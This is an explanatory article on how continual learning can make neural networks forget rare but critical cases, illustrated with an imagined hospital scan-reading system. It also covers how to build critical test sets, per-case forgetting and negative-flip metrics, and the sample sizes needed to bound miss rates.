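# How continual learning makes models forget rare but critical cases, and whether safety-critical systems can use it

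## What continual learning is, and what it means to forget a rare case

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, means training a model further on new data as they arrive, without retraining it on everything it has seen. The model is nearly always a neural network, and training a neural network on something new can wipe out much of what it could do before. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. When a model's mistakes can injure people, a narrower loss is also a worry and is harder to notice, because further training can improve the model on nearly all the cases it encounters and still remove its ability to handle one rare danger.

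The example throughout is an imaginary hospital. Its software reads scans and must raise an alarm when one shows a certain dangerous condition, which appears in 1 of every 1,000 scans. The hospital has replaced its scanners. The new images have a different contrast and grain, and the software makes more errors on them than it did on the old ones, so the hospital wants to train it further on the new images. The new scanners have produced 10,000 scans so far, and about ten of them show the condition.

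### What a network stores, and what a training step changes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A scan goes in as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights. The last layer produces a score, and the hospital's software sounds the alarm if the score is high enough.

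The network stores everything it has learned in those weights and uses the same weights for different scans, so there is no separate entry for the dangerous condition that an engineer could look up or lock. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the problem, explains that sharing weights helps a network handle unfamiliar or partly damaged inputs but is also the root cause of forgetting.

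Training changes the weights in small steps. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as one number. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.48. In practice the computer averages the gradient over a batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times. Each step uses only the examples in its batch, so a step that lowers the error on an ordinary scan also shifts weights the alarm depends on and may raise the alarm's error.

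Someone who runs such a model has roughly three options. The simplest is to leave the weights alone, which makes it a frozen model. Commercial chatbots are normally frozen. As the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading from a separate store of notes, and the conversation doesn't change its weights. The second option is full retraining, which trains a new model on the whole archive of old and new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to do this from time to time, even though it takes a lot of computing. The third option is continual learning, which trains the deployed model further from its present weights, mostly or entirely on the new data. From here on, an update means any change to a deployed model's weights through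 further training. For the hospital, the update that takes the least computing would be to train on the 10,000 new scans alone.

### The addition experiments

People who worked with neural networks in the 1980s knew that new training would disturb old learning, but they did not expect the disturbance to be as severe as it was. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues suggested the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

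The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They used a network that did addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that it had 28 input units to encode a problem such as 3 + 2, 50 units in the middle and 24 output units for the answer. McCloskey and Cohen first taught it the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. French reports that within one to five rounds of this training, correct answers on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer a single ones problem.

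Hetherington and Seidenberg replicated the result with two non-overlapping sets of 16 problems. Over five runs, the average number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five.

The network forgot because it trained on one block of problems and then another, without returning to the first. It had enough capacity to learn both. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the full set of additions throughout training, the same network learned them all.

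McCloskey and Cohen also compared networks with people. In an older experiment that French describes, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs, such as the nonsense syllable "dax" with the word "regal", and then learn new partners for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its recall of the old pairs again collapsed, which is why this kind of forgetting is called "catastrophic".

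Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached much the same finding by a different method, testing networks on standard memory procedures that present items one after another, followed by a test. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. He also found a defect that has received less attention. As learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined or fluctuated, when one would expect it to improve.

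Hetherington and Seidenberg thought that their colleagues had overstated the problem. After 40 passes through the twos, they trained their network again on the ones, mixed with a new set of "threes", and it relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, so the weights must have kept some trace of the lost sums. They attributed the collapse to a rigid training schedule that no child learning arithmetic would face. French accepts that much of what networks forget can be relearned quickly in this way, but notes that later work found cases where it can't.

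For the hospital the objection offers limited comfort, I should think any radiologist would agree.

Rapid relearning helps only if someone notices the loss and still has examples to retrain on. Until the model is retrained, it still misses the rare case, even if its weights retain a trace of it.

### Stability against plasticity

The addition experiments illustrate a tension in any learning system, which must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep the old. Freezing a model makes it perfectly stable but unable to learn, while training it hard on only the latest data may leave little of what it knew before. Most ways of reducing forgetting shift the balance between plasticity and stability, and van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi warn that reducing forgetting often weakens a model's ability to learn new material. Full retraining mostly avoids this trade-off, but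 it requires storing all the data and repeating all the computation.

The hospital needs both plasticity and stability to avoid harming patients. The software needs plasticity to stop misreading images from the new scanners, but it may lose the alarm if it isn't stable.

Researchers usually sort continual learning problems into three settings, which van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, call task-incremental, class-incremental and domain-incremental:

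- With new tasks, the model learns a series of distinct jobs and always knows which one it faces, as a person knows whether the instrument in hand is a piano or a violin.
- With new classes, the model must tell apart a growing number of categories, including categories that it met at different times.
- With new domains, the job stays the same and the inputs change in character.

The hospital's problem belongs to the last setting. In many experiments the change comes all at once, with a marked boundary between old and new, but a hospital may well replace its scanners one at a time. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi have a notation for gradual change of this sort, in which each new example comes from a mixture of sources whose proportions shift. For two kinds of scanner it reduces to

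next scan ~ (1 − π) × old scanners + π × new scanners

with π rising from 0 to 1 as the machines arrive. The dangerous condition, meanwhile, stays at about 0.001 of the scans from either source. This differs from the addition experiments in a way that matters. There, the ones problems disappeared from training altogether, apart from the two that both sets shared. In the hospital the critical examples keep coming, in a trickle.

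### Rare and critical are different properties

A rare case is a kind of input that makes up a very small share of the data. A critical case, which may be rare or common, is one where an error does serious harm. Anyone with the records can count how often a case occurs, but deciding how much harm an error does takes a judgement about consequences, which the training data do not contain.

A case can be rare or common, and either kind can be critical or not. The hospital's dangerous condition is rare and critical. A scan that shows a necklace the patient forgot to take off is also rare, but a radiologist won't be concerned if the software mislabels the necklace. For a self-driving car in a city, a red traffic light is critical and extremely common. The hospital's software files routine scans under "standing" or "lying down" all day, and which one it picks seldom matters.

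Red lights are an easier problem for continual learning because almost any batch of new city driving data contains plenty of them, and an update that damaged the car's response would immediately lower its average score. The hospital's dangerous condition is so rare that the average score can rise even when the software gets worse at detecting it. In an invented example using the 10,000 new scans, the software initially misreads 8% of the 9,990 ordinary scans and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. After the update, it misreads 4% of the ordinary scans and catches only three dangerous ones. Overall accuracy rises from 92% to almost 96%, with about 400 fewer errors on ordinary scans, but the software misses six more patients with the dangerous condition.

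### What counts as forgetting

Researchers have no agreed definition of forgetting, even for a seemingly clear case like the six missed patients. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, argue that forgetting is a loss of information inside the learner and should be distinguished from its accuracy, because a model can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. They also object to the common practice of scoring a model by how its results on old tasks change after new training. Such a score combines forgetting with backward transfer, where new learning improves performance on old tasks, so a gain on one old task can hide a loss on another.

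Their second point applies directly to rare cases. The first is harder to use in a hospital, where the model's output is what reaches the patient. It makes more sense to base safety decisions on the model's behaviour. By that standard, a model has forgotten a rare case if it handled that kind of input reliably before an update and, because of the update, no longer does. The comparison has to use only that kind of input, since rare cases barely affect the overall average.

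Three other faults can produce the same missed alarm, and they call for different remedies.

The model may never have learned the case. If the original training set held 20,000 scans, about 20 of them showed the condition, and the model may have caught only the most obvious ones from the start. Restoring the old weights reverses forgetting, but it doesn't help here because no earlier version was any better at detecting the condition.

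Distribution shift is a change, over time or between places, in a model's inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. It can make a model fail even if its weights haven't changed since it passed its tests. The hospital has this problem before any update, when its software still reads archived scans from the old machines as well as ever but makes more mistakes on new ones.

Loss of plasticity is a different fault, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after a long series of updates. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi cite 2023 work by Dohare and colleagues that found a substantial loss of plasticity in networks trained on one task after another. In the hospital, the software would train on the new scans but its errors on them would barely fall, while a fresh network given the same scans would learn them well.

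These faults can occur together, and a single missed alarm on a new scan isn't enough to tell which one caused it. Running both the old and the updated software on confirmed cases from both sets of scanners helps distinguish them. If the old version catches a case and the updated one misses it, the update caused the miss. If both versions catch the condition on archived images and miss it on new ones, the software has not forgotten the condition, but it fails to detect it on images from the scanners the hospital now uses. That is a likely way for an update to fail when it has about ten new examples to learn from.

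## How an update erases a rare case

An update can make the model stop flagging the dangerous condition even when all ten of the hospital's new scans that show it are in the training data with correct labels. We can see how by working out how a training step on one scan changes the error on another.

### The effect of one step on another case

Take a case c, say a scan that shows the condition, and a batch B of scans that the computer uses for one step. Write g_c for the gradient of the error on the case and g_B for the gradient of the average error on the batch. The step moves the weights by −η × g_B. When the move is small, the error on the case changes by roughly its own gradient times the move:

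change in error on c ≈ −η × (g_c · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the result is positive, a step for the batch also lowers the error on the case. If it is negative, the error on the case rises, which researchers call interference. If it is zero, as when the batch and the case depend on entirely different weights, the error on the case stays the same, to a first approximation.

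Now let the case make up a share p of the data. On average, the batch gradient is then (1 − p) × g_common + p × g_c, where g_common comes from all the other scans, and the rule becomes

change in error on c ≈ −η × [(1 − p) × (g_c · g_common) + p × (g_c · g_c)]

The last product is a gradient multiplied by itself, so it can't be negative, and its term always pushes down the error on the rare case. That term is the only protection the case's own examples provide, and its weight is p. In the hospital, p is 0.001, while any damage from the common scans has a weight of 0.999. If the two gradients were equally long and pointed in opposite directions, the damage would be 999 times as large as the protection.

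If the new data contains no examples of the case, p is zero and the protective term vanishes. The same happens when an agent avoids a danger so well that it stops encountering it.

Even with the hospital's few dangerous scans, most training steps have no protection against forgetting them. In batches of 32, the hospital's 10,000 scans make 313 batches, and at most ten of those contain a dangerous scan.

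### A model with two weights

A model small enough to check by hand shows the whole process. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, computes

output = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and sounds an alarm if the output is above 0.5. The common input is (1, 0) and the rare, dangerous one is (1, 1), so they share the first feature and only the second tells them apart. The old weights are (0, 1). They give 0 for the common input and 1 for the rare one, both correct.

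Then conditions change, and the right output for the common input becomes −0.6, while the right output for the rare input is still 1. Training on the common input alone can change only w1, because x2 is zero there and w2 has no effect on the output. The weights end at (−0.6, 1). The model now gives the correct output of −0.6 for the common input, but its output for the rare input is 0.4, which no longer triggers the alarm. The weights (−0.6, 1.6) would have fit both inputs perfectly, but the training data included no rare inputs that could change w2.

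Suppose instead that the rare input makes up 0.001 of the data, that η is 0.1, and that the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. If every step follows the average gradient, training goes like this:

| Step | Output for common input (right: −0.6) | Output for rare input (right: 1) | Alarm on rare input | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes | 0.18 |
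| 18 | −0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0042 |
| 60 | −0.60 | 0.40 | no | 0.00018 |
| 500 | −0.60 | 0.43 | no | 0.00016 |
| 2,000 | −0.60 | 0.51 | yes | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 | −0.60 | 0.78 | yes | 0.00002 |

The alarm fails at step 18 and works again at about step 1,825. By step 60 the average error has fallen by 99.9%, so an engineer watching that number would reasonably conclude that the update had finished.

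Recovery takes so long because only the rare input can raise w2, at a rate set by η × p. The alarm returns after about 0.18 / (η × p) steps, so a danger ten times rarer would stay undetected about ten times longer. With batches of 32, the hospital would go through its new scans almost six times in 1,825 steps.

The alarm also gives little warning before it fails. *STABLE* (2026), which proposes a training method that limits how far the weights drift, models forgetting as a shrinking margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores the alternative. In the two-weight model, the rare input starts with a margin of 0.5 above the alarm threshold. After seventeen steps the margin is nearly gone, but the alarm still sounds correctly.

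If the rare input in the example were (0, 1), it would share no feature with the common one. Training on the common input would then never change the weight the rare input depends on, and the model would still raise the alarm even with p at zero. The forgetting in the original example therefore comes from a shared weight that has to change to fit the common input. Rarity only determines how strongly training on the rare input counteracts that change.

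### Why new training hits sensitive weights

The first-order rule is least reliable when an update begins. A model that already handles a case well has almost no error left to reduce on it, so g_c is close to zero and the rule predicts almost no change. In the two-weight model, g_c is exactly zero at the start, yet the first step lowers the rare output from 1 to 0.94.

What the rule leaves out is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Once a model has settled on good weights for its old data, the rise in the old error is approximately

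½ × (move · H · move)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the old error. In some directions of weight space the old error climbs steeply, and in most it hardly climbs at all. The damage from an update therefore depends on how much of its movement goes in the steep directions.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found, in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, that training on a new task disproportionately changes a network along the old task's steep directions, where small changes to the weights do the most damage. An update chosen without regard to the old data should nearly always miss these directions, because a large network has an enormous number of directions and only a few are steep. But when they trained networks on one task and then on another, with no protection against forgetting, nearly 10% of the update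 lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. The update did roughly a thousand times as much damage as random changes of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the two sets of data can't be the whole explanation.

They trace this overlap to the old weights. Training tends to make each layer pass on a few strong combinations of its inputs and damp the rest. The new gradient travels forwards and backwards through those same layers, as does any change that would affect the old outputs, so both are confined to the same few directions. The effect needs at least two layers, so the two-weight model can't show it, and a real network may be more prone to forgetting than that model suggests.

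In the same experiments, the first-order rule accounted for little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement, whereas the curvature formula accounted for much of the early rise. The rule is still useful for seeing whether a step increases or reduces the error on a case that already has some, but a small inner product at the start of an update is not evidence of safety.

The proof is narrower than the measurements, because it covers only the first step of new training, in networks without the simple nonlinear function between layers, on new data made by rotating the old. Peng and colleagues measured damage averaged over a whole old task. A case that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes little to the directions in which that average rises steeply, so how much an update damages a rare case remains an open question. Rare cases are probably damaged too, since their outputs pass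 through the same layers.

### The temporary drop when an update begins

If the old model's gradients are near zero when an update starts, mixing old examples into the training data should offer little protection during the first steps. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found this in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* by testing networks after every training step, whereas researchers had usually tested only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly or fully recovered. They named this drop the stability gap.

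Infrequent testing can hide how far accuracy drops during training. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, with stored old examples mixed into the training, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each earlier task reached along the way averaged 0.5%. Testing only every thousandth step put that average low at 3.6%. In another experiment, which used handwritten digits at different rotations, raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees reduced final accuracy by 6.6 points, while the low point fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. A hospital whose new scanners produce very different images should therefore expect a deeper drop during training than its final test results suggest.

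De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the balance between two gradients, one from the old examples and one from the new data. At first the old examples produce almost no gradient because the network already fits them, so the new data determine nearly all of the change in the weights. As the error on the old examples rises, their gradient grows and the network learns them again, so much of what looks like retention is relearning. Penalties on changing important weights have the same flaw, since they are zero until the weights have moved.

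The two-weight model reproduces this even when the rare input gets half the weight in every step. Its output for that input falls from 1 to 0.83 by step 16 and then recovers, and the alarm stays on throughout. (In real networks, equal shares do not always lead to equal forgetting.) The drop is deeper and lasts longer when the rare input's share is 0.001. The output then falls to 0.40, and the alarm stays off for about 1,800 steps.

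Storing more old data doesn't remove the gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely at each switch. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in agents that learn by trial and error to balance a pole, even with full access to every earlier task. Averaged over 50 runs each, all four learning algorithms they tested showed a sharp drop after at least one switch. The gap can also appear when the kind of data stays the same. In *Chunking* (2023), a network received one body of data in successive portions, and its accuracy dropped at the start of each portion in all but one of the experiments. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*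 (2024) notes that other researchers have seen the gap in language models during further pre-training.

Hess and colleagues think the drop is avoidable in principle, because earlier work found paths between the old and new weights along which error on the old task stays low. Ordinary training doesn't follow these paths. Their first attempt to steer training along a better path, a preregistered experiment, showed no clear and consistent benefit.

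How much this matters depends on when the model is in use. A system that learns while in use makes decisions during the drop. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) argues for shrinking the drop for this reason, although its method did not improve final performance. A hospital that trains a copy of its software and installs only the finished version avoids using the model at its worst. But if it stops training too early, it could still install a version that hasn't recovered, and the table above shows how complete an update can look at step 60.

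### Losing one variant of a class

Rare cases often belong to a larger category that the model still recognises. The condition that the hospital's software detects might look different in a small minority of patients, and the software could stop recognising that variant while still catching the usual form.

Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) produced a loss of this kind with handwritten digits in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*. Their network learned the digits one at a time, from 0 to 9, using a continual learning method that protects earlier knowledge. In 90% of the training images of the digit 3, they set a square of four pixels in one corner to a fixed, faint brightness. The other 10% were left clean, and they tested the network only on clean images.

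The network recognised 92.85% of clean 3s right after learning them, but only 51.90% after learning the six remaining digits. Over the same sequence, a network whose 3s had all been clean fell from 99.54% to 89.33%. Accuracy on the other digits barely differed between the two networks. When the researchers replayed stored examples to protect against forgetting, accuracy on clean 3s fell from 97.76% to 72.15% with the squares and from 99.30% to 90.20% without them. The altered images did hardly any harm when the researchers trained networks on all ten digits together.

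The delay is worrying for anyone who approves updates, because the network would have passed a test given right after it learned the class. The damage came later, from training on digits that had nothing to do with the square.

This result is weaker evidence about rarity than it first appears, because the square appeared only on 3s and so gave the network a shortcut. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely on the square, and that the protective method then preserved this shortcut better than it preserved the shape of the digit. Clean 3s were in the minority, but they also lacked the shortcut. Proportion still played some part, since the loss became severe only when altered images made up a large share of the class. A hospital could accidentally create the same problem, for instance if most of its confirmed cases came from patients who already had a tube in place that shows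 on the scan.

### Whether rare cases go first

Evidence is mixed on whether networks forget rare examples before common ones, and the most direct test suggests they do not.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) supports the idea. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues tracked individual images during ordinary training on a single mixed dataset, and counted a forgetting event each time a network got an image wrong after getting it right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 31.3% of the images were never forgotten in any of five runs. The images forgotten most often tended to have wrong labels or unusual features, such as an odd background.

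Toneva and colleagues then ran a small continual learning experiment, training a network in turn on 5,000 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one. While training on the easily forgotten images, the network kept nearly all its accuracy on the stable ones. While training on the stable images, it lost much of its accuracy on the easily forgotten ones, more than it lost when the images were divided at random. Training on unusual images seems to help the network retain what it learned from typical ones, but training on typical images helps much less with unusual ones. However, they measured how atypical an image was, not how often its kind occurred, and a badly lit photograph of a common object is atypical without being a rare case.

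Vitaly Feldman's *Does learning require memorization?* (2020) argues, like related work, that when data contain many small groups, a model has to memorise individual unusual examples to predict well. Knowledge that rests on a few memorised examples seems fragile, so we might expect a model to forget it first.

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divided a dataset in half at random, trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded the point after which the network never got it right again. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it did not forget examples that were merely difficult.

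Their test of frequency used photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Each of the smallest subclasses made up about 0.16% of the data, close to the hospital's 0.1%. The size of a subclass strongly predicted how long the network took to learn its images but barely predicted how soon the network forgot them. So the claim that networks forget rare examples first is wrong as a general rule.

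Their theory explains why, and it agrees with the first-order rule. They analysed a simple model in which different kinds of input share no features. Training on common examples then has almost no systematic effect on a rare one, just as it had none in the two-weight model when the rare input was (0, 1). A mislabelled example has the same features as many correctly labelled ones, so each training step on those examples pushes the model away from the wrong label. Small random effects still build up, though, and with unlimited further training the model forgets the rare example too if the new data contain nothing like it.

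This is only partly reassuring for the hospital. Both halves of the data in these experiments came from the same source, so no shift like a change of scanners forced the weights for common cases to change. The second half also still included examples of each small subclass. Maini and colleagues report that a very small learning rate let the network learn the second half without forgetting the first, while a very large one could cause catastrophic forgetting.

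More recent work finds that rarity matters even when every example stays in the training data. In *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a dataset in which some classes had far fewer images than others. They measured how clearly the network's internal representation separated the classes. Separation of the rare classes improved until the 120th pass through the data and then declined, while separation of the common classes improved and stayed more stable. They interpret the decline as forgetting, with the common classes pulling the weights away from values that suited the rare ones. However, the result comes from one training method on one dataset, and overfitting to the few rare images might produce a similar curve.

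Together, the experiments suggest that rare cases are most at risk when they closely resemble common ones. A dangerous scan that looks almost normal shares nearly all its features with thousands of ordinary scans that should raise no alarm, so it is hard for the network to distinguish from a labelling mistake. By the reasoning of Maini and colleagues, the network should forget it early. The network may retain an unmistakable abnormality much longer, even if it is just as rare.

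That also makes it risky for a hospital to follow their suggestion of using early forgetting to find and remove mislabelled examples. They show that this can raise accuracy on a general test set. But when they trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones, which were unusual but correctly labelled. A hospital that cleaned its archive this way should have a radiologist check each scan before deleting it.

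## Listing the critical cases and testing whether they survived

To find out whether an update has damaged the alarm, the hospital needs scans that show the dangerous condition and were never used to train the software. Before training starts, it also needs to decide how many of these scans the software may get wrong. This can easily take more work than the update itself, mainly because such scans are scarce.

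### Drawing up the list and the test set

Engineers first list the critical cases. Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. If a patient could go home with the dangerous condition because the software misread the scan and no alarm sounded, the engineer asks what kinds of scan could cause that misreading. Incident records add cases that nobody would have predicted, such as a missed alarm that a radiologist caught by chance. Experts may also know that the condition looks different in some patients. Each such variant needs its own entry in the list, since the experiment with altered 3s showed that a network can forget one form of a class while still recognising the other.

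Next, the hospital builds a critical test set by collecting confirmed examples for every entry and keeping them out of training. It should split its data by patient, because two scans of the same person are nearly the same example. The diagnoses have to come from something other than the software's own alarms, such as surgery or later illness. Otherwise the set will contain only cases the old software caught, and the old software will look perfect.

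The test set also needs harmless scans, especially ones that resemble the dangerous condition, because software that flags every scan would pass a test containing only dangerous cases. If about one scan in a thousand shows the condition, an update that adds false alarms on 1% of ordinary scans gives radiologists about ten new false alarms for each real case.

The hospital has only ten scans of dangerous cases from its new machines, and it can't train on any that it keeps for testing. Its archive from the old machines may hold hundreds, but the test needs cases from both. The hospital probably has to borrow confirmed cases for the new machines from other hospitals that use them.

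The third step is to decide, before training, how much loss to tolerate on each case. A team that sets the limit after seeing a two-point fall will probably decide that two points is acceptable. The limit should reflect how much harm a miss does, whether a person would catch it later, and the harm of not updating, since the old software is already misreading scans. Small permitted losses can also add up over many updates.

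Finally, the hospital runs the old and updated versions of the model on the same scans, at the alarm thresholds it would use in practice, and records both results for each scan. The law may also require other tests.

### What the usual scores leave out

Most research on continual learning uses a few standard scores. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on test set j after the k-th round of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined two scores for a model that has finished T rounds:

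average accuracy = (1/T) × sum of a(T, j) over all T test sets

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × sum of [a(T, j) − a(j, j)] over the first T − 1 test sets

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed measuring from the best earlier accuracy instead:

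forgetting of task j = highest earlier a(l, j) − a(k, j)

In their example, accuracy on one task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. Backward transfer compares the last score with the first and gives a loss of 0.2, while forgetting measured from the peak is 0.3. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) makes a similar correction for language models with a changing memory, because a net figure can miss an ability that a model gained and later lost.

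In the hospital example, one test set contains scans from the old machines and another contains scans from the new ones. If the update makes the software miss every dangerous scan from the old machines, accuracy on the old test set falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, because those scans make up only 0.1% of it. With the largest drop, backward transfer is −0.001, forgetting from the peak is 0.001, and average accuracy over the two sets falls by 0.05 points. Chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy on 10,000 scans by about 0.3 points. If the update also corrects the software's errors on 1 in 500 of the ordinary scans from the old machines, backward transfer becomes positive. Measuring from the peak doesn't help, because the peak is also an average over the whole test set.

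The remedy is to score each critical case separately. For a critical case c, let s(c) be the share of its test examples that a model handles correctly, which for the dangerous condition is the alarm's sensitivity. Then

forgetting on c = s_old(c) − s_new(c)

and worst-case forgetting is the largest of these values over the whole list. Some recent work on language models reports something similar. *InstructReplay* (2026) gives the largest decline on any of five benchmarks next to the mean decline, and Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure how often attacks get past a model's refusals separately from its score on ordinary tasks.

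A model can lose little accuracy on average but much more on one task. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small language model on a new classification task and then tested it on four older tasks. At one learning rate, accuracy on the older tasks fell by 2.0 points on average and by 9.6 points on the worst-hit task. When they tripled the learning rate, the average loss rose only to 3.0 points, but the worst loss roughly doubled to 19.6. Accuracy on the new task rose by about 10 points at both learning rates. These figures are averages of two runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

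Accuracy can drop and recover during training, so the hospital should test the exact version it plans to install. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a language model whose accuracy on old facts fell, then began to recover partially once the model had learned the new ones. For a system that learns while in use, the lowest accuracy it reaches also matters. De Lange and colleagues measure this as "minimum accuracy", averaged over the earlier tasks, but a safety test would report it for each critical case.

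### Negative flips

Forgetting on a case is still a net figure, because newly caught examples offset newly missed ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted the losses alone. They call an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip, and define

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / number of test examples

For a single critical case, forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the share of examples that changed from wrong to right.

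Gains can offset losses almost completely. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a language model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. The model lost the right answer on 3.56% of the test items and gained it on 3.61%, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that such gains and losses shouldn't cancel, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also correct for guessing, which creates flips on multiple-choice tests without any change in knowledge. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show negative flips on a quarter of them. With k options per question, they subtract the rate expected from guessing:

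(1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

This assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the options, which isn't how a scan reader fails.

Harmon and colleagues' argument is only partly right for the hospital. If an updated model misses six patients it used to catch but catches six others with the same condition, the same number of people are in danger. But someone should still review the six newly missed scans. If they have something in common, the model has probably forgotten a variant of the condition that should have been on the list.

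Full retraining also produces negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If each copy alone was right on about half of those, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on about 5.2% of the test images. Replacing a much older, weaker network with this classifier greatly reduced the error rate but still caused negative flips on about 3% of images. Starting from the old model's weights and training on more data didn't eliminate negative flips either.

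So a fully retrained model needs the same critical test as an updated one, and demanding no negative flips at all would rule out nearly any change. The hospital could retrain its software twice with different random starts to see how many flips chance alone produces. Yan and colleagues offer another yardstick, the relative negative flip rate, which divides the observed rate by the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently:

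relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

When a smaller network was trained twice, negative flips made up 6.44% of the test images. Independent errors would have produced 21.1%, so the relative rate was about 30%.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% by training the new network to match the old one's outputs, with six times as much weight on examples the old one had got right. The error rate rose by about 0.2 points. Averaging the outputs of sixteen networks for both the old and new models reduced flips to 1.70%, but running each model then took sixteen times as much computation. These rates cover a thousand categories of photographs, so they don't show whether the remaining flips fall on rare images. In another test, the flipped images tended to be ones for which a group of networks gave uncertain predictions, so dangerous scans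 that look almost normal may be more likely to flip.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the same idea to deliberate tampering by also counting inputs on which the old model withstood manipulation but the new one does not.

### How many rare cases a test needs

Suppose the updated software catches all n dangerous scans in the critical test set. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

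Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a drug is harmless. The table uses the exact formula, and its last column assumes the hospital finds its cases among ordinary scans.

| Dangerous scans tested, none missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Ordinary scans needed to find them |
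|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

If the hospital kept all ten of its new dangerous scans for testing and the software caught every one, the software might still be missing a quarter of such patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. A hospital that wants the 1% guarantee for a variant of the condition therefore needs 300 examples of that variant.

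Even 300 cases may be too few in practice, because good software can fail the test by bad luck. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. To show a miss rate below 1%, the hospital needs about 474 cases if it allows one miss and about 630 if it allows two.

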